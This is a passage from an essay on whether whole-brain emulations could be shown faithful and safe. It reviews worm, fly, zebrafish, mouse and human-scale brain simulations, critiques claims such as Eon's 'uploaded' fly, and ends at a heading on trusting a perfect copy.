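The limit on that shared movement has to be much stricter than 0.18 a year, because biases add up faster than random changes. Over ten years, random changes of 0.18 a year would typically add up to 0.18 × √10, or about 0.57. A bias stays below that total over ten years only if it is less than 0.057 standard deviations a year. With the same rough figures, testers would need about 800 emulated people to detect a bias that small after one year, but only about 15 if each lived ten simulated years.

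Even this standard is too loose for the traits that matter most to safety. Some people become corrupt over ten ordinary years, especially after gaining power, so an emulation could stay within the normal range of human change and still become dangerous.

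## What simulations of worm and fly brains have shown

Nobody has yet built an emulation accurate enough for slow changes in its character to matter. The most complete attempts model the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, whose wiring researchers have mapped in full. In both animals, researchers can also switch single neurons on or off and check whether a model predicted the result.

### Four decades with the worm's wiring

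An adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise each of them in any worm. John White and others published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, no one has fully emulated the animal.

Some of the delay came from the diagram. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the diagram had a major gap in the ventral cord, which contains many of the neurons that drive the body's muscles. Researchers had tried to fill the gap by assuming, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Even a complete diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, and it doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neurons are also tiny, so researchers have recorded the voltages of only a small fraction of them.

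OpenWorm, an open-source project, began in 2011 to simulate the whole worm in software. It produced a soft simulated body that crawls when programmers impose waves of muscle contraction on it. The project also has models of the nervous system, but these don't yet generate the worm's range of behaviour by themselves.

BAAIWorm, a model that researchers in Beijing published in 2024, connects detailed models of 136 neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The researchers took the connections between neurons from the worm's wiring diagram, but had to adjust the strengths of those connections until the correlations between neurons matched recordings from living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. However, the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and many other sets of strengths might have matched the same correlations.

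### Switching on one neuron at a time

Two neurons can be correlated because one drives the other or because a third drives both. To find out which neurons influence which, researchers have to activate one and watch the rest. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head.

They bred worms whose neurons became active under purple light and glowed more brightly when active. They held 113 worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. The second neuron was more likely to respond if the two were directly connected, but in many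 connected pairs it reliably did not respond.

A signal can reach a neuron by several routes, so synapse counts alone don't predict what a stimulus will do. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network from its wiring, stimulated the simulated neurons and compared the results with their measurements. The simulation's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair of neurons. Pairs with larger predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones. But agreement was still poor when they chose the strength and sign of every connection to best fit the measurements, so missing strengths and signs are unlikely to explain all of the error.

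Some signals don't travel through the wiring. Worm neurons release neuropeptides that drift to other cells, and these can act in less than a second. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. Predictions from the wiring were also somewhat better for the mutants than for normal worms, though still poor.

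This may matter less in a human brain, because peptides have much further to drift. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at about a seventh of the normal speed, so their signals may not be typical.

Responses to stimulating the same neuron also varied in size, timing and even direction, and sometimes there was no response. Differences between worms and changes in each worm's internal state probably explain some of this variation. An emulation would need to reproduce how the worm's state affects its responses, as well as the average response.

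A simulation built from the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than simulations built from wiring did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* has since described stimulating simulated neurons one by one to produce a map that could be compared with the real one.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

A very simple model of the fly brain works surprisingly well given these results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) present the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

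1. They represented each of 127,400 neurons by the same point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and then resets and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds.
2. They labelled each neuron excitatory or inhibitory. Software had predicted the transmitter at each synapse from its appearance under the microscope, and a majority vote settled the label for the whole neuron.
3. They made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses, with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition.
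4. They multiplied every strength by one constant, 0.275 millivolts per synapse. This was the only number they fitted. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular motor neuron, MN9, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

When a neuron fires, the input to each of its targets jumps by the strength of the connection and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The target's voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so one synapse raises it by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, which would take about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once, or fewer acting repeatedly.

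The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it. In a typical experiment, Shiu and colleagues made some sensory neurons fire at random times, ran the model for one simulated second, and repeated this 30 times.

The researchers concentrated on feeding. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so they could check predictions about MN9 by watching whether flies extended the proboscis. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight would activate MN9. It did less well at identifying the neurons a fly can't feed without, picking out three of the five that experiments had found.

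These predictions depended on the wiring. With the true map, sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, they did so in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The model also made new predictions that experiments confirmed. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, previously thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in living flies with light and found both effects. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, three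 inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's effect, so the direct synapse counts alone would not have been enough to predict the result.

Some of the fly model's failures have likely explanations. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that was holding the movement back. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Flies fed less when Shiu and colleagues disrupted Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, so the model may fail here because it lacks neuropeptide signals, as the worm models did.

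The predictions were not very sensitive to the fitted constant. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 85% or 88%. Mistaking excitation for inhibition, or the reverse, did more damage. The transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit fly neurons, and the model assumes that it always inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

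This tolerance doesn't show that a living fly brain could withstand a 30% error. In a brain near a critical point, a 1% error can double the activity, but the model has no ongoing activity to amplify. Most of the tests also measured only whether a neuron responds or whether the fly moves, which can hide large errors in firing rates. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute rates are probably wrong.

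### Where the 91% and the 95% come from

The 91% is the share of 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments. Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from a single screen, in which Shiu and colleagues activated one type of neuron at a time and checked whether the proboscis extended.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

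The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause the movement, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the other 58 predictions was 84%.

People later cited both percentages as if they measured how accurately a model simulated a fly's behavior. In a newsletter republished by Human Progress, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues don't give that figure for the model's accuracy, and it probably comes from the screen. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited a simulated fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He didn't explain how this was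 measured, but it equals the score of the earlier model, which had no body and so produced no behavior.

### Training a wired network to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the connectome and used training to find other properties, such as how fast each type of neuron responds. Shiu and colleagues put the number of these free settings at 734, compared with one in their own model. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, which kept the number small for a network of tens of thousands of cells.

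The researchers trained the network to estimate movement in videos, which they assumed the circuit had evolved to do. They didn't train it on recordings of neurons, but afterwards compared its simulated neurons with real ones. According to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, the model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the findings of more than two dozen earlier studies.

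This method works only if modellers know what a circuit is for, and motion detection is an unusually clear case. Nobody could describe the task of a person's prefrontal cortex precisely enough to train a model on it. Training on a general idea of good judgement would produce good judgement in general rather than the scanned person's own.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also points out that the visual model isn't a copy of any particular fly. Its builders sampled many instances of the circuit in the connectome to make a template, then used that template across the visual field.

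### Eon's fly gets a body

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The video drew millions of views. Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and presented it as a first step towards human uploads, which he expects to be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the virtual fly worked. The company had combined the brain model of Shiu, who now works there, with the visual model and an existing simulation of a fly's body, which has 87 joints. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds.

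1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands. One neuron sets forward speed, two control steering, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

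Controllers in the body simulation, rather than the brain model, determine how the legs move. Their designers had already trained them to imitate real flies. The model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons help turn commands from the brain into steps in a living fly. It also uses the output of only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the cord. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects movement. The company describes the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

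*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain: "if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward". This criticism of the video seems right. The 2024 experiments provide independent evidence that the brain model links sugar to feeding and dust to grooming through roughly the right neurons, but the video doesn't test this further. Eon didn't release the code, according to *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, whose author rebuilt part of the system in about three days.

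Eon's Shiu told the magazine The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by his claim. He conceded to The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that the fly "isn't a perfect replica", but said that uploading comes in levels. "Partial emulation", the existing term for an incomplete copy, fits Eon's fly better than "upload", which most people take to mean that the original animal is now in the computer.

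### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. Although worms have no legs, the virtual fly walked with realistic, coordinated leg movements.

The fly's body produced 148 signals about the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a knee. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the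 recorded joint movements of real flies. The worm's synapses and the random sensory connections never changed, so all the learning took place in the decoder.

A simple case shows why this can work. When the fly takes regular steps, its leg signals rise and fall rhythmically, and they make the worm's neurons rise and fall too, each with its own delay. Suppose one neuron's activity follows sin(ωt) and another's follows cos(ωt), where ω sets the pace. The sum

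a × sin(ωt) + b × cos(ωt)

can be a rhythm of any size and timing, depending on the numbers a and b. A decoder that learns suitable numbers for each joint can produce coordinated stepping from just these two neurons. The real decoder was much more flexible than this sum and had activity from many neurons to work with. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have served just as well as the worm.

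They didn't test that, as reviewers for the journal *eLife* complained. The reviewers also suggested that walking may be an easy case. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm for walking but fail for a behaviour like navigating by sight. These are fair limits on how far the result generalises, but realistic walking is still weak evidence of a fly's brain, even if a worm's brain can't control every fly behaviour.

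The sphinx parodies Eon's fly but doesn't match it exactly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the fly's components, but Eon's own post describes connections set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. In both the sphinx and Eon's fly, the ability to walk came from recordings of real flies and was stored outside the simulated brain.

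One reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. They could have shuffled the wiring and checked whether training still succeeded, or switched off particular neurons in the simulation and compared the effects with the same experiment in an animal. Watching the model walk for longer wouldn't have helped. The 2024 fly model passed both kinds of test, at least for feeding. Its builders also didn't train it on the behaviours it predicted, apart from fitting the one constant to the response to sugar.

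For a human emulation, the equivalent of the decoder might be a language model that turns simulated brain activity into fluent speech. The copy could then pass a long conversational test because of the language model's abilities, even if the simulated brain contributed little. Testers would need to examine the simulated brain's activity directly and check that damage or drugs affected the copy as they affect people.

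### A map with a nerve cord, and flies that play games

In September 2026 Janelia, an American research institute, released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with help from Google. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Unlike the map used for Eon's fly, it includes the ventral nerve cord, so in principle a simulated brain could control a body through the fly's own circuits.

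Those circuits do much more than relay commands. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a study of another fly, found that most of the influence on motor neurons comes from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Local loops largely control each leg, and long-range neurons link these loops together. The new map shows the loops, but modellers still have to work out how strongly each motor neuron makes its muscle contract and how the sensors in each joint respond.

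Within days, hobbyists were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes one project in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the fly brain will learn from the damage. In another project, the wiring controls Mario in *Super Mario 64*, who jumps around and repeatedly walks into walls.

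Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The creator of a simulated fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, acknowledged that it had been overtrained on one song, didn't work on others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, as Brunton had done on purpose, or changed the connection strengths until the system played well. After such changes, the wiring diagram still limits which neurons can connect, but the connection strengths no longer match the fly's.

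Mineault was glad to see the public playing with real data and thought some science might come of it. But he found that getting a complete loop to work through an intact connectome is an unsolved research problem.

### The kind of fidelity these models reached

None of the models has trajectory fidelity, and their builders didn't try for it. BAAIWorm comes closest to statistical fidelity, because the correlations between its neurons' activity roughly match those in real worms. The visual model also matches how neurons typically respond to moving images. The feeding model doesn't have the right firing rates, so it falls short even of statistical fidelity.

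The model meets a small part of what dispositional fidelity requires, since it correctly predicted how flies would react in conditions nobody had tested. But these reactions are reflexes that nearly all flies share. A real fly's reaction to sugar also depends on whether it is hungry, and the model doesn't include hunger. Eon's walking fly and the sphinx behave like flies because their builders added that behaviour by imitation, so it isn't evidence of any of the three kinds of fidelity in the brain.

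None of these simulated animals has shown lasting learning like the original's. The brain in Eon's fly is a very simplified emulation with frozen weights, and Andregg acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories. The *Doom* project tries to add learning by stimulating dopamine neurons, but this helps only if the simulated synapses then change as a real fly's would.

No one has yet shown that a model kept an individual's traits, either. Each of the two adult fly maps comes from a single animal, so it may contain traces of what that fly had learned, but nobody tested the flies beforehand to find out what to look for. A convincing experiment would be to train several flies to avoid different smells, scan their brains, and check whether each copy avoided the smell its original had learned to avoid. No fly or worm model has passed such a test, which is modest compared with what a human emulation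 would have to preserve.

So far the main obstacle has been missing data rather than chaos. The worm models lacked the strengths and signs of connections and the effects of neuropeptides. The fly models lacked normal background activity, the effects of internal state and, until September, the nerve cord. But the fly results are weak evidence of how much trouble chaos would cause later. Shiu and colleagues simulated a brain with no background activity for one second at a time and averaged 30 runs. Small differences therefore had little opportunity to grow, and the averaging hid any that did.

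The fly is also a favourable case for learning about a brain from its wiring. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little from one animal to the next and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model with the right wiring and crude synaptic strengths can therefore capture much of how flies typically behave. Applied to a human brain, the same approach would probably lose much more of what makes some people more honest than others.

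## What simulations of fish, mouse and human-scale brains have shown

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse or human brain, so modellers of larger animals can't start from one, as the fly modellers did. Some build mechanistic models out of simulated neurons and synapses, and hope that realistic activity will emerge when the parts interact. Others train a general-purpose artificial neural network on recordings until it predicts what the recorded neurons will do. No part of such a network has to correspond to a real neuron or synapse, so it is a simulation and not an emulation, however good its predictions are.

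### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A zebrafish larva is transparent, and it is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers can record neuron by neuron. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) tests how well models can forecast the activity in one such recording. For two hours, a six-day-old fish with its head held still and its tail free saw nine visual conditions, from drifting stripes to darkness. A microscope tracked calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, in 71,721 neurons, taking 0.9 seconds per frame. Each model receives either the last 4 or the last 256 frames and must predict the next 32, about half a minute of activity.

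Two simple methods serve as baselines for the trained models. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response when the fish saw the same thing before. Most of the models beat both baselines in most settings. But when they received only 4 frames, a few seconds of activity, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline at predicting activity 30 seconds ahead. Models that received 256 frames did better.

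Among models that used individual neurons' activity traces, those that combined information across neurons had no clear advantage over those that predicted each neuron's activity from its own past. Brains work through connections between neurons, so a model that predicts equally well without information from other neurons probably captures little of how the fish's brain works. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, which probably helps the fish learn and remember.

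Nobody knows the noise ceiling for this fish, so it is unclear how much better a forecast could get. ZAPBench's slow frames also make forecasting easier in one way, because a model only has to predict slow changes in average activity. In Nolte and colleagues' simulated rat cortex, two runs from the same state diverged substantially within 20 milliseconds, and a single ZAPBench frame lasts more than 40 times as long. The benchmark therefore cannot test trajectory fidelity.

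Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had an AI system write and repeatedly revise its own forecasting programs, and the result beat the original ZAPBench models at every forecast distance except one frame ahead. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) uses different fish recordings and reports an average error below 0.02 in predicting each neuron's probability of spiking at the next step. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a neuron's average probability of spiking is 0.01, a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of only 0.01.

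### A good forecast from the wrong circuit

A model can forecast neural activity well without learning how a brain works. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski showed this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), using a simulated fish whose circuit they knew completely. Its 36 units turn visual motion into commands to swim or turn. The researchers had an AI system search for programs to predict the units' activity while the fish saw three patterns of motion, and held back a fourth as a test.

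The best program's errors on the familiar patterns were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. It had largely missed the connections from early visual units to later ones, and had compensated with connections among the later units that the real circuit doesn't have.

The researchers then gave the search an outline of the circuit, including which units connect to which, but not how strongly or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search performed much better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory, and their relative strengths. Its error in estimating how units affect one another was less than a thirtieth of the first program's.

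When its visual input was cut off, the true circuit forecast activity less accurately than the assumption that activity would stay at its recent average, because the circuit falls quiet without input. A real brain receives smells, touches and signals from the body that nobody records, so a faithful emulation could forecast its activity less accurately than a crude fitted model. Testers who relied on forecasting accuracy might then reject the better copy.

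The simulated circuit was an easy case because it was tiny, the researchers could observe every unit, and they supplied the outcomes of its only random process. The ZAPBench fish offers a harder test. After recording its brain activity, researchers imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, and in February 2026 they were preparing to release a map of its wiring.

### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

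The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) measured both the activity and the wiring of neurons in the same cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Over 14 sessions, researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced and imaged the tissue, and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

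In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to these recordings. They trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice and froze it. For the MICrONS mouse, they then fitted only the links from the shared network to each neuron and the parts that account for the mouse's eye movements, running and alertness. Each session supplied about 42 minutes of training data.

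The researchers tested the model on videos it had not seen. They divided the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. The median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained on a single session. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the model captured very roughly a third to three fifths of the predictable part of a typical neuron's response.

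In other mice, the same method predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from training, such as moving dots and noise patterns. For neurons that respond strongly to lines at a particular angle, the model typically predicted that angle to within 4°.

A model that scored 1 would still miss much of what the mouse's brain was doing. The noise ceiling for a visual response depends on how much the response varies when the mouse sees the same video again. Random transmitter release causes some of that variation, but so does whatever the mouse is remembering or expecting. An emulation would have to reproduce how those memories and expectations shape activity.

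In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict more of this variation by giving a model the brain's recent activity as well as the video. They trained it on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 323 sessions with 73 mice. The scores below are correlations between the model's predictions and a neuron's activity on a single occasion. They are not corrected for noise, so they should be lower than Wang and colleagues' scores even for an equally good model.

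| What the largest model received | Correlation over one second |
|---|---|
| The previous second of activity | 0.25 |
| The previous second of activity and the video | 0.34 |
| The activity of 256 other neurons, including during that second | 0.30 |
| The activity of those 256 neurons and the video | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation. Nobody has worked out how much of the rest is noise and how much comes from parts of the brain that the microscope didn't cover. Increasing model size stopped helping much at around 80 million parameters, while adding recordings kept helping, though slowly. For a model with 5 million parameters, using 40 times as many recording sessions raised the first score from 0.18 to 0.22.

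Forecasting gets harder when a model has to learn from one part of a session and predict a later part. In *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings from many regions of the mouse brain, this was so difficult that the results did little to separate good models from bad ones.

Models with similar scores can also differ internally, as they did in the simulated fish. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks of different designs on the same recordings from three mice. Two of the networks predicted neural activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the researchers used each network's internal activity to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had, they were right 78% of the time with the first network and 61% with the second.

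### What each kind of model offers a safety case

A model fitted to recordings made before the scan could help testers check an emulation, because it can partly substitute for the original brain. Wang and colleagues propose using their fitted model for further experiments on the MICrONS mouse. If an emulation of that mouse responded to a new video differently from what the fitted model predicted, testers would know which neurons to examine.

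But a fitted model is least reliable in situations unlike those it learned from. The mouse model worked on new kinds of stimulus and the unrestricted fish program didn't, probably because the mouse model had learned from natural videos, which combine edges, textures and movements in many ways, while the fish program had learned from only three patterns. Likewise, recordings of a person's ordinary life might be enough to predict how they would respond to a new film, but not how they would respond to gaining control of a thousand copies of themselves.

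A mechanistic model gives testers more to examine, since they can compare how drugs and damage affect the model with how they affect living brains. If its parts and rules are right, there is also reason to expect it to behave correctly in situations that nobody recorded. A fitted model would give no such reason, even if it matched every recording. The first premise of the safety argument, that a faithful copy keeps the person's values, depends on the copy behaving correctly in those unrecorded situations.

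The two methods can also be combined. In both the second fish program and the model of the fly's motion detection, the connections came from a map and the remaining settings came from training. An emulation of a person would almost certainly need the same combination, since no scan could supply every setting.

### Building cortex from its parts

The best-known attempt to build a mammal's brain from its parts was the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. The plan was to reconstruct a small column of rat cortex in biological detail, then work up to whole brains and eventually a human one. In 2009 Markram told an audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years.

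In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, which Nolte and colleagues later used for their experiments on noise. Its builders recorded a sample of real neurons, sorted them into types, filled the volume with neurons of each type, and had an algorithm place synapses where the neurons' branches came close together. The model reproduced several experimental results that nobody had tuned it to match. For example, some of its neurons fired in step with their neighbours and others fired more independently, as in living cortex.

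Those results support the model as a description of typical rat cortex. They couldn't show that it matched a particular rat, because the builders had combined data from many animals and estimated the wiring.

Markram's ideas also shaped the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that began in 2013. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and it later shifted towards building shared tools and databases. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without having simulated any mammal's whole brain in detail, though it left models and software that other researchers can use.

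In 2025, researchers in Japan and the United States produced the largest detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex. It had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It represented each neuron as a tree of compartments with its own internal currents. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

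The Allen Institute, whose scientists helped build the model, suggests using it to study how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention. A model of typical cortex is enough for those purposes. The builders had to estimate nearly all of the wiring because existing maps cover so little of the cortex. Their run is good evidence that a computer can simulate millions of branched neurons, but its size and speed are not evidence that the simulated activity matches a mouse's.

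### Why a human-scale simulation emulates nobody

One simulation already has as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Each second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. At the higher firing rate, simulating a day would take about four months.

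To check the software, the researchers inserted a small test network into the simulation and also ran it separately on ordinary processors. The spikes occurred at the same millisecond in both runs. This is a useful check that the chips solved the equations correctly, but it doesn't test whether the equations describe a brain.

Lu and colleagues took the anatomy from MRI scans of one co-author. They divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks and set the number of neurons in each according to its amount of grey matter. A block of cortex received about 830,000 on average. They set the probability of a connection between any two blocks using a second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres but can't show in which direction a fibre carries signals. Using these neuron counts and probabilities, the software assigned individual connections at random. It gave each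 cortical neuron about 1,000 inputs, whereas a real one can have 10,000.

The researchers set the synapse strengths by fitting a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons, to functional MRI recordings of the same person. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which indirectly indicate how active each block of the brain is. An algorithm kept adjusting the strengths as it worked through the recording, and the simulated signals reached an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. This high correlation is unsurprising, because the algorithm was constantly correcting the model to match those same signals.

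A picture-rating task was a better test because Lu and colleagues fitted only the input to the primary visual area and let the activity spread through the rest of the simulation. The author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The average correlation between the simulated and real brain signals fell to 0.53, and it was 0.35 in the brainstem. Lu and colleagues also used the real brain scans to derive a formula relating brain activity to the ratings. When they applied it to the simulated activity, the resulting ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.575. But the simulation's input was derived from signals in the author's visual cortex as the author looked at each picture, so that input may already have contained some of the information about the ratings.

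The simulation is still not a copy of the author. Randomly exchanging the connections of neurons of the same type within a block would produce new wiring that fits the MRI data as well as the old, and the simulated scans would look almost the same. Doing this to the author's living cortex would destroy much of what the author had learned. The synapse strengths are just as generic, because they are drawn from the same distribution for all neurons of the same type in a block.

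Running the simulation for longer wouldn't turn it into a person either, because it has no lasting learning, no delay between a spike and its arrival, and only four types of synapse. It has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as Shiu and colleagues' fly model, but the fly model comes closer to an emulation because its wiring comes from an actual fly.

### What carries over from small brains

The methods that worked in small animals should be useful in larger ones. Wiring maps narrow down the possible mechanisms, and experiments that switch neurons on or off reveal errors that forecasts do not. Particular findings, such as the fly model's success with a single constant for all synaptic strengths, may not carry over.

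Even basic rules for inferring a neuron's effects from its chemistry can differ between species. The fly model treats glutamate as inhibitory, but glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in a mammal's cortex. Researchers who learned these rules in flies would have to revise some of them for mice.

Researchers can also find the same neuron in different flies, so Shiu and colleagues could test a map of one fly's brain against experiments on others. Mouse cortex has recognisable neuron types, but a given neuron generally has no exact counterpart in another mouse. Wang and colleagues' shared network worked in new mice, which suggests that mice process images in similar ways, but the researchers still had to fit each neuron's link to the network from recordings of that neuron.

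An emulation would have to infer most of those individual properties from anatomy, because most neurons in a mammal's brain will never have been recorded. In the MICrONS data, a neuron's visual properties and its anatomy appear to be related, but only loosely. A simple classifier given a neuron's fitted visual properties identified which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. Emulation needs a much more precise inference in the opposite direction, from a neuron's structure to its behavior.

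The shortage of recordings gets worse as brains get larger. ZAPBench covers most of a fish's brain, while even the largest mouse recordings miss more than 98% of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in the same brains remain sparse. The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. In a human brain, they would have to do this for nearly all neurons.

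The missing information matters more when behavior depends on learning. Testers can check a fly model's reflexes against what is normal for the species, but there is no such standard for whether a particular person would report a friend's fraud. A model of the average human cortex could match every typical pattern of activity and still get that wrong.

Researchers could test this approach in mice before anyone tries it with a person. They could use some mice to develop rules for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecular labels, then apply those rules to a new mouse without using recordings from it. If the model's predictions for the new mouse came close to the noise ceiling, including after training had changed the mouse's behaviour, the model would have recovered from anatomy at least some of what that mouse had learned.

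## Whether a copied person, or an incomplete copy, would be safe

Nobody has yet shown that a model kept the character of an individual animal. Even if researchers solved every problem described so far and could copy a person perfectly, the safety argument would still depend on its fourth premise. This premise is that the copy would stay trustworthy despite being able to think very fast, exist in thousands of instances and rewrite parts of its own mind.

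### The case for trusting a perfect copy

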